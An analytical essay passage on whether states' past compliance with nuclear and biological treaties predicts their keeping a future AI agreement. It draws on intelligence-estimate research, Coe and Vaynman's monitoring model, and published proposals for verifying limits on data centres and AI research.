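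When cheating is rare, most accusations may be wrong. If 10 of 100 states cheated, these figures would produce three true accusations and nine false ones. If compliant states were as likely to be accused as cheating ones (f = d), an accusation would carry no information about whether a state was cheating.

These figures concern honesty about the old treaty, and a forecast about AI also depends on how far that honesty carries over. In the earlier illustration, 80 per cent of the states that will keep an AI agreement and 60 per cent of those that will break it had a good biotechnology record, which raised a forecast from 50 per cent to 57. If those percentages instead describe states that really kept their biotechnology promises, a clean record raises the forecast to 56 per cent when d is 0.9 but only to 52 when d is 0.3, so it adds almost nothing when carry-over and detection are both weak.

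### American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes

Nobody can measure d directly, because that would mean counting the programmes that stayed secret. The nearest substitute is research on how well intelligence agencies have judged foreign nuclear programmes. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied 16 of the 25 or so states that may have tried to build a bomb. Their conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of an article they published in 2014, found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. They attributed this mainly to policy, and less to the agencies' culture and organisation.

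Koch reported in *Weapons grade* that by 2010 Montgomery had counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery noticed that estimates of North Korea's programme seemed to follow American policy. In the 1990s, when Washington was talking to Pyongyang, analysts judged that North Korea had enough plutonium for a few bombs. In the early 2000s, when relations soured, they concluded that it also had a secret programme to enrich uranium. Koch reported that the uranium judgement now looked dubious.

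In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall containing about 2,000 centrifuges. The 2002 warnings about its enrichment programme may have exaggerated how far the work had gone, but they were not simply a false alarm. People who assess intelligence agencies face the same difficulty as the agencies, because they can compare an estimate only with what has been revealed so far.

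There were also serious errors in the other direction. After the Second World War, American agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and the head of the Manhattan Project expected it to take 20 years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Americans had done much better against Nazi Germany a few years earlier. The historian Vince Houghton, whose book Jackson introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, thinks this was because one general had run the whole effort against Germany. If he is right, d depends on the technology and also on how hard and how well somebody looks.

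India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, also came as a surprise. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had told ministers to expect six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but said India could probably hide preparations for a mere demonstration. An American inquiry later found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to a test, and that each group of intelligence collectors had assumed another was responsible for finding hard evidence. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence had still not found proof of Israeli nuclear weapons by 1985, when newspapers were already reporting them.

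Alexander Bollfrass, who compared the estimates of several countries' agencies, is much more favourable. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political-science website, he calculates that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for continental European agencies. He also finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), by Nicholas Miller, falls between the two. It covers nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. About 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early mistakes.

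Part of the disagreement comes from what each counted. Montgomery and Mount judged each country's programme as a whole and looked only at countries that may have wanted a bomb. Bollfrass counted separate estimates, so a run of correct reports that a country was still far from a weapon could outweigh one bad miss. But this doesn't explain why they disagree about which kind of error is more common, and that question is still open.

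None of these success rates can be used as d. Overestimating how fast Libya was progressing is a different mistake from accusing a country that had no programme, and a list of known programmes leaves out undiscovered ones. Miller's study is the most relevant to the formula because it grades judgements of what countries intended rather than how far they had got. But its overall success rate does not separate false accusations from missed programmes.

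Bollfrass's later article, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (2021), suggests when false accusations are most likely. He compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and found that the agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. They usually described a country's current equipment accurately but had far more trouble judging its intentions, and extra information did not reliably help. Both findings are discouraging for AI, because Washington and Beijing already believe they are in a race, and analysts would have to judge intentions, since the same chips can serve a chatbot or a weapons laboratory.

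Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for biological weapons. The two largest known secret programmes, Biopreparat and Iraq's, suggest a low d, because outsiders learned their full extent only after insiders defected.

### Germs, uranium and computers

The three technologies leave very different traces for an outsider to find.

| | Pathogen research | Nuclear material | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
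| Sites | Ordinary-looking laboratories, many with medical work | A small number of large plants and reactors | Huge data centres for the largest models, small clusters for many experiments |
| Power and heat | Little | A lot from reactors, much less from modern enrichment plants | As much as a small city at the largest sites |
| Main physical input | Organisms and equipment with peaceful uses | Uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can measure | Advanced chips, which a few companies make |
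| Staff | Biologists, whose skills are common | Specialists in a few fields | Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers able to advance the frontier |
| Knowledge | Methods and genetic sequences, easy to copy | Designs, which are useless without the material | Code and trained models, easy to copy |
| What a clean record shows | Very little | A good deal about declared material, less about hidden plants | Something about the largest training runs, little about small-scale research |

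Under the formula, a clean record is stronger evidence of honesty for nuclear material than for other technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that international inspectors aim for a detection probability of about 90 per cent when a state diverts a significant amount. If they achieve this, a clean inspection history should raise a 50 per cent belief that the state is honest to about 91 per cent. The paper uses the same detection figure for enrichment at undeclared plants, which seems optimistic because inspectors visited Iraq regularly before 1991 and missed its secret enrichment work.

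Inspections still help to find hidden work. Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates tended to be better where inspections were stricter, even though inspectors were checking only declared sites. But inspections can also make a state look worse as it becomes more open. South Korea accepted wider inspection rules in 2004 and admitted that year that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without reporting it. Knox and Squassoni (2021) list South Korea and Egypt among the countries with unreported nuclear activities. A state that had done the same experiments but refused the wider rules might have a clean record today.

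AI is unusual in that some parts of its development are easy to see and others are nearly invisible. Training the largest models takes buildings full of chips, with cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of American data centres from permits and overhead images, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as one tool among several for checking compliance with a future agreement. Researchers would have fewer permits to read in a more secretive country.

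Inventing better methods takes much less equipment. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that about half the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. He calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so anyone trying to improve on the leading models would eventually need equipment that is easier to detect.

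Twenty years without a known breach of a limit on giant data centres would be real evidence of compliance. The same record under a ban on certain kinds of research would show about as little as a clean record under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Showing enough without showing too much

States rarely agree to inspection, which is odd if it makes records so much more informative. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In the model, a deal has to pass two tests.

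The monitoring must first be good enough to make cheating unattractive. Let p be the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and m the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let G be what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, c the cost of trying, and L what it would lose if the deal collapsed. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the state will comply if

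(p + (1 − p) × m) × L ≥ p × G − c

The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss. It includes p because everyone learns of the cheating once the weapon exists. Suppose p is 0.2, G is 100, c is 4 and L is 20. The right side is then 16 and the left side is 4 + 16m, so monitoring has to catch at least 75 per cent of attempts. If p rises only to 0.22, monitoring has to catch 87 per cent. The faster a state could arm, the more closely others must watch it. Sometimes spies and satellites are enough, but otherwise the state has to let inspectors in.

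The second test is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. An inspection that shows a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack it. If monitoring has to catch 75 per cent of attempts to cheat, but catching more than 60 per cent would expose the inspected state to attack, no deal can work, even if both states would prefer one to an arms race.

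Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would reveal weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it wanted assurance about Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons each side could monitor by itself. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its programmes, because Saddam believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him.

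Iraq's case shows why obstruction is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. An honest state with other secrets also has a reason to refuse inspectors. In 2002 American analysts thought the lack of direct evidence was what they should expect from a government so good at hiding things. By that reasoning, a clean record is equally likely whether or not a state is cheating (a likelihood ratio of 1), so no result could have cleared Iraq. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this danger because its monitors can miss cheating but never see cheating that isn't there.

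They have a good reply to people who blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. They argue that hawks can block a treaty largely because the other side cannot safely accept the monitoring that would satisfy the hawks. Their evidence comes from three cases that they chose themselves rather than at random, though these are important cases that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

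Their reasoning suggests that inspecting AI would be easiest where private companies own the data centres and the buildings hold few military secrets. It would be harder where the armed forces use the same machines, and in countries such as China that keep much about their economy and politics secret. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that control is hardest when a technology's military uses are difficult to tell from its civilian ones and mixed in with them. Both are true of AI. Inspectors could also expose commercial secrets, including trained models worth billions of dollars.

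Governments can respond by leaving out of a treaty whatever they can't check. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 test-ban treaty excluded underground nuclear tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive verification. By analogy, an AI treaty might cover large data centres and omit research. A clean record under that treaty would provide no evidence about research, however well the inspectors did their work.

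### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

Researchers have published many designs for such checks since 2025, and they agree on two basic tasks. Inspectors would need to confirm that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that no large undeclared ones exist.

The search for undeclared sites is the more familiar task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on satellites, heat, electricity use and chip sales records. It argues that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying such methods on American export controls first. It describes in-person visits as established but invasive, and remote video tours as less intrusive. It also notes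 that these methods detect violations but do not stop them.

Checking what the chips in a known data centre are doing is newer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and evidence from people such as whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be independent, so that if one fails the others still work. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against people trying to defeat it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at its connection to the outside world, which avoids having to trust the chips. This would supply raw evidence of what the cluster did, but somebody else would still have to establish whether that work was allowed.

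Limits on research are the hardest to check. Scher lists 28 possible methods, starting with whistleblowers, and says some are not ready for use. One method is to have an AI system screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that the screening system was reliable. He also suggests short-notice inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which have never been used. Scher thinks AI systems may soon do most AI research. They would be harder to find than human researchers, but inspectors could monitor them more closely without violating anyone's privacy.

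The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, although some would need large investments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but that visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding level of auditing, designed to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Nobody has measured d for any of these proposals, because nobody has run such a system against a government that was trying to cheat.

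### Catching a breach in time

A breach discovered after ten years adds to a government's record, but the discovery may come too late to help the state that relied on the treaty. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* for Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

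Gan argues that computers keep improving during the pause, so the later a state secretly resumed work, the faster it would catch up and the less time the other would have to respond. In his example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would initially need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six. Faster catch-up requires more monitoring, which starts to cost more than the agreement is worth in the 19th month. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months, little more than half of Plan A's five years. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement would last about 25 months if the two sides also matched each other's safety research.

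The exact months mean little, because Gan took his inputs from a scenario and assumed how much each country values winning. The mechanism is more believable, and it implies that a d of 0.9 over ten years might be plenty for a forecaster judging character but far too slow for a government relying on the treaty.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If states see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination, an agreement is stable under the paper's other assumptions as long as a cheat would have less than a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. Monitoring would only have to be quick enough to keep a cheat's chances below that.

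### Whether good inspection makes the past irrelevant

Coe and Vaynman write that with sufficient monitoring "there is no need for trust". If so, governments negotiating over AI could ignore each other's records and concentrate on inspections. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose that, judging by their records, one country has a 10 per cent chance of cheating and another has a 30 per cent chance. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheats, the chance of an undetected breach is 1 per cent for the first country and 3 per cent for the second. If they catch only 30 per cent, the chances are 7 per cent and 21 per cent. Better inspection therefore reduces the gap between the two countries from 14 percentage points to 2, even before counting the cheating it would deter.

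But inspectors can only report on an agreement that is still working. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A state can also reinterpret the terms, as the Reagan administration did in 1985 when it announced a broader reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that allowed tests of space-based defences. These moves were all public, but that did not restore the agreements.

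Coe and Vaynman allow for some of this. In their model, a state can openly shut out inspectors and then arm, and a deal lasts only if the state would not benefit from doing so. They are right that leaving openly lets the other side react at once. That warning helps the other side less in AI if a state can build up a large stock of chips while complying and then needs only months to use them.

Detection also achieves nothing if the other side does not respond. In past cases reviewed in a CIA publication, policymakers often ignored timely intelligence about nuclear programmes. A government considering a breach would therefore look at its partner's record of punishing breaches, which is not the record forecasters usually discuss.

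When inspections are strong, a state's old secret breaches matter less, because inspectors would probably catch a new one. But a history of leaving treaties, obstructing inspectors or stretching the terms matters as much as it would without strong inspections. The United States, for example, has repeatedly left treaties.

The case for relying on records is strongest where inspection is weak. Many of the tools for checking a ban on AI research are not ready, so a government that signed such a ban next year would have to decide whether to trust the other side based on little more than its past conduct. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, according to New Books Network, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. At such times a rival's old record is a doubtful guide to its new leaders, which may be a reason to want inspections.

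The agreements most like an uninspected AI agreement also produce the least informative records. Violations of the Biological Weapons Convention are so unlikely to be detected that a clean record barely distinguishes states that comply from those that cheat carefully, so it is a weak guide to how states would behave under a ban on AI research.

The most useful evidence would show how a state behaved when it thought nobody could check, but such evidence usually appears years later. Outsiders could not confirm that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit on its nuclear tests until Moscow let them bring instruments to the site, and they did not learn the extent of its germ programme until a scientist defected.
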